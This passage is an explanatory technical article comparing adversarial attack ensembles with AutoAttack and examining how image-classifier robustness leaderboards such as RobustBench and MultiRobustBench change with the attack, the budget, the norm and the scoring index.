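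The ensemble also did better at the single budgets that AutoAttack normally uses, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet. With 12,000 queries, robust accuracy under the ensemble was 1.5 points lower on average across the held-out models, with drops of 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 drop, which is the relevant one here, corresponds to seven more successful attacks per 1,000 images.

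The training norm matters even more than the dataset. The table averages the published results over all 30 models, including those that Scionis and colleagues used to build the ensemble. The last column shows how much lower robust accuracy was under the 12,000-query ensemble than under AutoAttack.

| Models | Number | AutoAttack's optimality | Ensemble's optimality | Reduction in robust accuracy |
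|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for l2 | 4 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, trained for l∞ | 12 | 97.8% | 99.7% | 0.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, trained for l0, l1 or several norms | 4 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.0 points |
| ImageNet, trained for l∞ | 10 | 96.4% | 99.4% | 2.2 points |

AutoAttack comes much closer to the frontier on l2-trained models than on l∞-trained ones, though the reason is unclear. On the l2-trained models, the ensemble has no advantage over AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5, and on the one by Engstrom and colleagues, AutoAttack fooled one more image in 1,000 than the ensemble did. AutoAttack is therefore sufficient for measuring a standard l2 defence at the usual budget. The ensemble is mainly useful for measuring whole curves and for testing models trained against a different norm.

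Query counts are harder to compare because AutoAttack's count depends on whether the goal is robust accuracy at one perturbation budget or a whole curve. At one budget, AutoAttack used fewer than 200 queries per image on the Stutz model, while even the smallest ensemble may use 4,000. For a whole curve, AutoAttack has to run at many budgets, which would take over 40,000 queries per image if, on average, half the images withstood the attacks at nine of them.

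### Does the comparison favour the ensembles?

AutoAttack doesn't return a smallest distance, so Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct its curve. They ran it on each model at nine percentiles of the frontier distances and at the standard budget, then joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve is convex (falling steeply, then flattening), a straight line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker.

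The error could be large at the end of the curve. Suppose the frontier ends at 4 and has an average distance of 0.8, and that 10% of the correctly classified images survive at 1.6, the last budget tested. If those images have an average distance of 2.0, the true area beyond 1.6 is 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04. A straight line from 10% at 1.6 to zero at 4 gives an area of ½ × 0.10 × 2.4 = 0.12. The extra 0.08 would lower the score by 0.08/(4 − 0.8), or 2.5 points, so an attack that matched the frontier would score 97.5% instead of 100%, which is close to AutoAttack's average on the l∞-trained CIFAR-10 models.

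The error can't be this large on every model, because AutoAttack scores more than 99% on most of the models trained for other norms. The results at a budget of 0.5 also involve no interpolation, and the ensemble still does better there on the l∞-trained models. On the adversarially trained network of Paiton and colleagues, robust accuracy falls by about 0.6 points for each 0.01 added to a budget near 0.5. At that rate, a difference of 0.7 points would mean perturbations about 2% smaller. The ensemble's advantage on l∞-trained models is therefore real, but the optimality scores may exaggerate it. Comparing robust accuracy at all ten tested budgets would show by how much.

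The frontier also favours the ensembles because it comes from the same pool of attacks. If AutoAttack finds a smaller perturbation than any attack in the pool does, the frontier doesn't change and AutoAttack gets no credit for the new minimum. If every attack in the pool misses a perturbation, the ensemble can still score close to 100%. This is a serious risk with defences that mask gradients, because the pool contains only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't evaluate these defences faithfully. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and a tester could add Square Attack to the ensemble by recording its distances.

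The test on held-out models is also easier than it sounds, because nine of the 13 come from the same paper or code release as one of the training models. All four l2-trained CIFAR-10 models are in the training set, so the held-out results don't test l2 attacks on l2 defences. The ensembles' average optimality differs by less than 0.4 points between the training and held-out models, which Scionis and colleagues take as evidence that the allocation works on unseen defences. The experiment supports using the ensembles on further models of familiar types, but it is weak evidence that they would work on a new kind of defence.

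### Maximising the lowest score instead

The greedy rule maximises average optimality, so it can leave an unusual model with a low score. With 17 models, raising one model's score by 5 points adds 0.29 points to the average, while raising the other 16 by 0.4 points each adds 0.38. If both options took the same number of queries, the rule would select the second, even if the first would improve the model with by far the lowest score.

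A max-min rule would choose the allocation q that solves

maximise the smallest score_m(q) over all models m, with the total queries in q at most Q,

where score_m(q) is the ensemble's optimality on model m and Q is the query limit. Suppose one allocation scores 99%, 99% and 80% on three models, and another scores 91% on all three. The average favours the first allocation by 92.7% to 91%, while the minimum favours the second by 91% to 80%.

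If the greedy rule used the minimum score instead of the average, it could stop too early. For example, if two models tie for the lowest score at 80% and each needs a different attack to improve, neither attack alone raises the minimum, so the rule stops. One remedy is to set a target, such as 90%, and count each model's score only up to that target. The rule can then choose where to add queries using the average of these capped scores, so improving any model below the target still counts. If every model reaches 90%, the tester raises the target and tries again, until the target can't be reached within the query limit.

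On these 30 models, the change would probably make little difference under the 12,000-query limit. The ensemble's lowest l2 score is 99.1% on the training models and 98.4% on the held-out ones. The change could matter more for a set that included the Xiao and Zhang models, where single attacks differ widely. Neither rule gives much weight to the hardest images, because both use the optimality score. A tester who cares about those images would need to choose queries by a high percentile of the distances.

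### How much do 17 attacks add to one?

An ensemble of attacks adds less when one member is already strong. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured this for l∞ attacks in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. Their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) is a form of PGD whose loss is the largest wrong-class probability minus the true class's probability. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the other classes have logits of 3 and 1, the loss is 0.12 − 0.87 = −0.75. PMA uses only one of the two probabilities in its loss for the first 25 of its 100 steps, then uses the full difference.

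Xie and colleagues tested ten highly ranked CIFAR-10 defences, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Starting with PMA, they added 16 more attacks one at a time and kept every success. Compared with PMA alone, the full ensemble lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.28 percentage points on nine of the models and by 1.36 points, from 68.43% to 67.07%, on the tenth, a defence called Mixing. They describe the gap between one attack and 17 as less than 1%, but their largest figure, 0.99 points, compares the ensemble with AutoAttack instead of PMA.

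Adding one well-chosen attack, a targeted APGD with the DLR loss, gave about 70% of the full ensemble's total improvement on the nine models, though less than half of it on Mixing. This agrees with the l2 results for AutoAttack, where an untargeted and a targeted APGD together found everything that all four attacks found.

Multiplying the logits by 100 makes PMA's loss almost exactly −1 and its gradient vanish, as with cross-entropy. A single strong result on these ten models therefore doesn't make PMA safe to use alone on a new defence.

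The gains also look small partly because robust accuracy at one budget changes only when a perturbation crosses that budget. An ensemble can find smaller perturbations for many images without changing robust accuracy at that budget. On Scionis and colleagues' held-out CIFAR-10 models, increasing the queries from 4,000 to 12,000 lowered robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5 by only about 0.2 points, but it reduced the average shortfall from the frontier over the whole curve from 0.8 to 0.3 points of optimality.

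## How defence leaderboards change with the attack, the budget and the norm

A defence leaderboard compares models under a fixed set of attacks, the reverse of an attack ranking. A defence can therefore rank high either because it is robust or because those attacks are weak against it. Its rank also depends on the perturbation budget and the norm used to measure the perturbation.

### What RobustBench measures and which models it admits

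For its l2 leaderboard on CIFAR-10, RobustBench runs AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5 and reports each model's robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues admit only models that meet three conditions:

- The gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero. Defences that round their inputs to a few levels fail this test.
- The forward pass has no random component, so the same image always gets the same label.
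- The model does not run an optimisation loop to classify an image. This excludes methods like Hedge Defense.

Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, and no standard attack works reliably on all of them. Croce and colleagues concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they would rather exclude some defences than greatly overestimate their robustness. A new entry also needs a public paper and the trained model, which its authors may share privately. RobustBench tests each model only under the kind of perturbation it was trained to resist, so a model trained for l∞ robustness doesn't compete on the l2 leaderboard.

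AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that meets all three conditions. It reduced the k-winners-take-all network to 18.5% accuracy under an l∞ limit, but accuracy fell to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because a search without gradients should rarely beat them.

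RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks from outside researchers. It lists each model's AutoAttack accuracy alongside the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, and it describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary tests. The lowest figure is a worst case over all attacks reported for that model, so a model that has attracted more adaptive attacks has faced a harder test.

### The leading l2 defences

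The table shows the top five l2 entries that Croce and colleagues list in version 1.1.1 of the RobustBench software, dated 11 April 2025 (PyPI, *recent updates for robustbench*, 2025).

| Rank | Defence | Paper | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wang, larger network | February 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| 2 | MeanSparse | June 2024 | 95.51% | 84.33% |
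| 3 | Wang, smaller network | 2023 | 95.16% | 83.68% |
| 4 | Rebuffi, with extra training data | March 2021 | 95.74% | 82.32% |
| 5 | Gowal, with extra training data | October 2020 | 94.74% | 80.53% |

The list has 20 defences, and only the top three come from papers first released after 2021. It had probably not changed by July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) also reported 20 robust l2 models and the same average accuracy on unaltered images (91.79%). The l∞ leaderboard had 98 models.

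The l2 leader may depend on which of RobustBench's two accuracy figures is used to rank the models. MeanSparse modifies a network after training by removing small variations in its internal features. On the l∞ leaderboard, RobustBench gives a MeanSparse model 75.28% under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the network it modifies. An adaptive version of APGD, which replaces the MeanSparse operation with a smoother one when computing gradients, lowers the MeanSparse result to 73.10%. That is 0.6 points below the original network instead of 1.6 above it, and it moves MeanSparse from first place to second. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figures and still calls MeanSparse the most robust model.

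The l2 figures suggest a similar reversal. Bunzel's average robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 76.36% for the 20 l2 models, while the figures in the software average 76.21%, a difference of about 3 percentage points when summed over the models. If most of that comes from MeanSparse, the model scores about 87% under AutoAttack alone and would lead the l2 table. This is an inference from two averages, but MeanSparse would need only 0.65 of those 3 points to overtake Wang's larger network.

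### A stronger attack at the same budget

Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 defences trained for different norms, which allows comparisons that RobustBench doesn't make. The table shows how many of 1,000 images each of three models still classified correctly under AutoAttack and under the 12,000-query ensemble, both at an l2 budget of 0.5.

| Defence | Trained for | AutoAttack | Ensemble | Lower of the two |
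|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | l∞ | 711 | 703 | 703 |
| Cui | l∞ | 709 | 701 | 701 |
| Engstrom | l2 | 703 | 704 | 703 |

Engstrom's model is last of the three under AutoAttack and first under the ensemble, while Wang's stays two images ahead of Cui's. Under the ensemble, the counts for the two l∞-trained models each fall by eight images, and Engstrom's rises by one. Taking the lower of the two counts for each model leaves Wang's and Engstrom's tied. In the full list of 20, the only other change in order is that Maini's model overtakes a different Engstrom model, which is l∞-trained.

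A gap of eight images is too small to establish the models' order on CIFAR-10 as a whole. If only one of two models survives the attack on 100 of the 1,000 images, the standard error of the gap is about 10 images. The choice of images also affects the accuracies. What appears to be the same l2-trained Engstrom model scores 69.24% on RobustBench and 70.3% on these 1,000 images, a larger difference than changing the attack caused.

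The attack's effect is systematic, however. As shown earlier, the ensemble has no advantage over AutoAttack on the l2-trained models but is usually stronger on the l∞-trained ones. A leaderboard that mixed the two groups and used only AutoAttack would therefore slightly favour the l∞-trained models. RobustBench avoids this by keeping the groups apart on its l2 leaderboard. An unusual design such as MeanSparse's is a greater risk to that ranking than the choice between two strong general-purpose attacks.

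A small gap between two defences is hard to interpret even on the full test set, because both measured accuracies are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. Suppose the true robust accuracies of two models are 65% and 62%, and the attacks measure 66% and 67%. Both measurements are valid bounds, but they rank the weaker model first. Correcting this error requires a better attack on the second model, and testing more images would not help.

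### Curves that cross

Even with perfect attacks, researchers would still have to choose a budget. Dong and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should compare defences by their whole robustness curves, because two curves can cross and the better defence then depends on the budget. Their benchmark included only two l2 defences on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues objected that it left out some of the best defences and attacks, and that in a few cases it reported higher robustness than the defences' own papers had.

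Scionis and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger set. They ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 defences at each. Under l2, 17 of them moved by at least five places across the budgets. For example, Wang's model leads Maini's by 70.3% to 58.9% under the ensemble at 0.5, but it loses accuracy faster as the budget grows and falls behind at a budget above 0.5.

The figure of 17 covers the whole range of budgets, so it makes the ranking at 0.5 look more fragile than it is. At very small budgets, the order is close to the order of accuracy on unaltered images, which is a different quality from robustness. At very large budgets, few images survive, so a handful of images can move a model several places. For example, the adversarially trained network in the first section's table kept only 2.7% of images at a budget of 2, or 27 in 1,000. Large moves at the two ends are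 weak evidence about whether 0.5 and a nearby budget, such as 0.75, would give different leaders.

### The Defence Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose an index that uses the whole curve and so doesn't require a choice of budget. For each image x, let d(x, f) be the smallest perturbation that the attack ensemble finds on defence f. The defence frontier keeps the largest of these distances over all the defences:

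d_def(x) = the largest d(x, f) over all defences f.

It describes an imaginary model that resists attack on each image as well as the best real one does. The index divides one area by another:

Defence Optimality Index of f = (area under f's robustness curve) / (area under the defence frontier's curve).

Both areas run from zero to the budget at which the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. That end point is the largest distance for any defence on any image, so it never cuts a distance short. As shown earlier, the area under a robustness curve is then simply the mean distance over all images, with misclassified images counted as zero. The index is therefore

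(mean distance for f) / (mean of each image's largest distance over the defences),

provided that the ensemble eventually fools every model on every image. Suppose two defences have these distances on four images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Mean distance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% | 0.6 | 60% |
| Defence E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 50% | 0.8 | 80% |
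| Defence frontier | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |

D is perfect at the usual budget, but E has the higher index because its distances on the last two images are so large.

The index depends on the pool of defences, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, but less than their warning suggests. Suppose a third defence, F, has distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 5.0. The frontier's mean rises from 1.0 to 1.85, which lowers D's index to 32% and E's to 43%. E still leads D because both scores have the same denominator. For a single norm, a new defence can change every score but can't reorder the existing defences. An attack's optimality score lacks this property. A different attack ensemble or set of images can still reorder the defences.

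F scores 72% and ranks first, although a perturbation of 0.1 fools it on three of the four images. The index used to rank defences weights each image in proportion to its distance, so the images that are hardest to attack count most. These same images count least when attacks are ranked by optimality.

### What the index does to the ranking

The next table compares ten of the 20 defences under the 12,000-query ensemble. Each model's rank among the 20 is in brackets. Using the same attack throughout separates the effect of the budget from that of the attack.

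| Defence | Trained for | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 | Index, l2 | Index, l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade | l2 | 77.1% (1) | 82.0% (1) | 54.5% (12) |
| Augustin | l2 | 73.4% (2) | 70.4% (4) | 49.0% (14) |
| Sehwag | l2 | 73.3% (3) | 74.2% (2) | 49.6% (13) |
| Engstrom | l2 | 70.4% (4) | 63.7% (5) | 43.2% (17) |
| Wang | l∞ | 70.3% (5) | 59.5% (8) | 83.7% (3) |
| Cui | l∞ | 70.1% (6) | 58.3% (9) | 83.8% (2) |
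| Rebuffi | l∞ | 66.7% (8) | 60.5% (6) | 78.0% (6) |
| Gowal, largest model | l∞ | 62.7% (13) | 54.2% (16) | 87.7% (1) |
| Jiang | l1 | 62.2% (14) | 73.9% (3) | 43.3% (16) |
| Maini | l1, l2 and l∞ | 58.9% (15) | 60.4% (7) | 45.6% (15) |

When defences are ranked by the l2 index instead of by accuracy at a budget of 0.5, Jiang's model rises from 14th to third and Maini's from 15th (16th under AutoAttack) to seventh. No other defence moves more than four places, and Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.80. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from these two models, whose training included l1 perturbations.

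Jiang's model is 8 percentage points less accurate than Wang's at a budget of 0.5, but its mean distance is 24% larger, so it must do much better at larger budgets. Whether it deserves third place depends on how much those budgets matter. The index gives budgets from 2.0 to 2.1 the same weight as those from 0.4 to 0.5. If we join the points for the adversarially trained network in the first section's table with straight lines, 53% of the area under the curve is at budgets above 0.5 and 23% is at budgets above 1. More than half of such a model's index would therefore come from perturbations larger than RobustBench allows.

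The order on the l2 index is the same whether the ensemble has 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries, so the extra queries don't matter much. But the three ensembles use the same kinds of gradient-based attack and may miss the same perturbations. The stable order also doesn't make small differences meaningful. If the standard deviation of the distances on a model is about equal to their mean, 1,000 images give a standard error of about 3% of the mean, or 1.8 points for a model with an index of 58%. Comparing models on the same images reduces the error, but the 0.1-point gap between Rebuffi in sixth place and Maini in seventh is still far too small to rank one above the other.

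### Why keep a fixed budget?

A test at a fixed budget measures how often an attacker can cause an error by changing an image by at most that amount. The index also includes budgets large enough to change an image's true label. If a perturbation of size 3 makes a cat look like a dog, a model that still classifies the image as a cat shouldn't earn credit for it.

Results at a fixed budget are also easier to compare. Two laboratories that test different models at a budget of 0.5 on the full test set can compare their accuracies directly, but to compare index values they would need the same defence frontier. Scionis and colleagues address this by releasing a fixed pool of reference defences. Reporting the mean distance as well would let readers compare models without the pool, as long as the attacks and images are the same.

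If a leaderboard uses a single budget, designers can optimise for it. A model trained to resist perturbations of 0.5 may lose its robustness just beyond that point, and the leaderboard wouldn't show it. Reporting accuracy at several stated budgets, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, would reveal this and keep each number easy to interpret. For a single score, one could cap each distance at the largest budget of interest and take the mean. In the example with four images, a cap of 0.5 gives D a mean of 0.5 and E a mean of 0.35. At a cap of 1, they tie at 0.6, and above that E leads. The cap is also a choice of budget, but an explicit one, whereas the hardest images in effect set the budget for the index.

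The curves are better than any of these scores for choosing between two defences. If one curve lies above the other at every budget that matters, the choice of score is irrelevant. Scionis and colleagues use this to save queries. They compare a new defence after 4,000 queries per image with an established one after 12,000, and reject the new one if its curve is already lower everywhere, since more queries can only lower it further. This treats the established defence's result as final, but a better attack on that model could still reverse the verdict.

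### A different norm, a different order

Changing the norm reorders the defences much more than changing the attack does. Gowal's largest model has the highest index of all 20 defences under l∞ but is 16th under l2. Rade's l2-trained model is first under l2 and 12th under l∞. The correlation between the two orders is only 0.05 across the 20 defences, and it falls to −0.55 without the three models that are last under both norms.

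Most of this reflects what the models were trained to resist. Apart from the Stutz model, the 11 defences trained for l∞ take the first 11 places under l∞. Under l2, the four l2-trained models take four of the first five places, with Jiang's l1-trained model in third. A mixed ranking therefore mainly shows which defences were trained for the norm being tested. It is still useful to someone who expects l2 attacks and doesn't care how a model was trained, but it is a poor way to compare training methods.

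The l2 and l∞ rankings agree more closely within each training group. The four l2-trained models rank in the same order under both norms. For the 11 l∞-trained models, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.30 on the index, but 0.70 when the ensemble tests them at the standard budgets of 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l∞. Much of this gap comes from Gowal's largest model, which ranks first on the l∞ index but third at the standard l∞ budget, and falls from 13th at the standard l2 budget to 16th on the l2 index. Part of the apparent effect of the norm therefore comes from the large budgets that the index includes.

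Scionis and colleagues also computed the index for l1 and l0 (the number of changed values). A defender who doesn't know which norm an attacker will use could combine the four scores, but which defence ranks first then depends on whether they take the mean or the minimum.

| Defence | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | 63.4% | 81.9% | 73.9% | 43.3% | 65.6% | 43.3% |
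| Rade, l2-trained | 50.1% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 54.5% | 62.7% | 50.1% |
| Maini | 64.6% | 60.0% | 60.4% | 45.6% | 57.7% | 45.6% |
| Gowal, largest model | 36.0% | 25.5% | 54.2% | 87.7% | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Jiang's model has the highest mean of the 20 defences, and Rade's has the highest minimum. Maini's model, the only one trained on several norms at once, is third by mean and second by minimum.

The pool of defences can affect the order here, because each norm has its own frontier. If a new defence doubled the mean distance of the l1 frontier, every existing l1 score would halve. The lowest scores would then be 41.0% for Jiang, 32.1% for Rade and 30.0% for Maini, so Jiang would also rank first by minimum, even though none of the three models had changed.

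### Average and worst case over types of attack

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, extend the comparison beyond norms. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, including l1, l2 and l∞ perturbations, colour shifts, small movements of pixels and elastic distortions. Each type has 20 strengths, which makes 180 attacks. For each one, they calculate

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (the defence's accuracy) / (accuracy of a model trained against that attack).

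Each defence's accuracy under an attack is divided by that of a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. If the ResNet-18 keeps 80% accuracy and the defence keeps 60%, the ratio is 75%. One leaderboard ranks the defences by their mean ratio over the 180 attacks, and the other by their lowest.

Different defences lead the average-case and worst-case rankings. A defence by Madaan and colleagues, trained on three norms with extra data, has the highest average score, 67.76. An l2-trained model by Rebuffi and colleagues is second with 65.44. The worst-case leader, which scores only 3.30, is an earlier defence by three of the benchmark's authors, trained against perturbations limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. The top three models in the worst case rank fourth to sixth on average and have the lowest accuracy of all the models on unaltered images. The worst-case leader classifies 72.5%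 of those images correctly, compared with 88.9% for the average-case leader.

The worst-case scores are too low to be a good basis for choosing a defence. All 16 models do worse on their worst attack than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. The top two models score 3.30 and 3.04. If the specialist ResNet-18 keeps 50% accuracy on the attack, that gap is 0.13 percentage points of accuracy, or 13 images in 10,000. Like the lowest optimality of an attack, the minimum score is more useful for detecting a failure than for ranking the models that share it.

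A single type of attack can also determine the overall worst-case score. When Dai and colleagues trained models for longer, the average score generally rose while the overall worst-case score fell. They traced the fall to elastic distortions, since the worst-case score for every other type of attack improved. Stopping training early to protect the overall worst-case score would have meant losing robustness to the other eight types, but the average alone would not have revealed the growing weakness to elastic distortions.

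l2 attacks make up one ninth of the average, so a high place there is weak evidence of l2 robustness. The worst-case score is also more lenient than the per-image worst case that AutoAttack and the ensembles approximate. It takes the lowest ratio after averaging each attack over all the images, while a real attacker could distort one image and shift the colours of the next.
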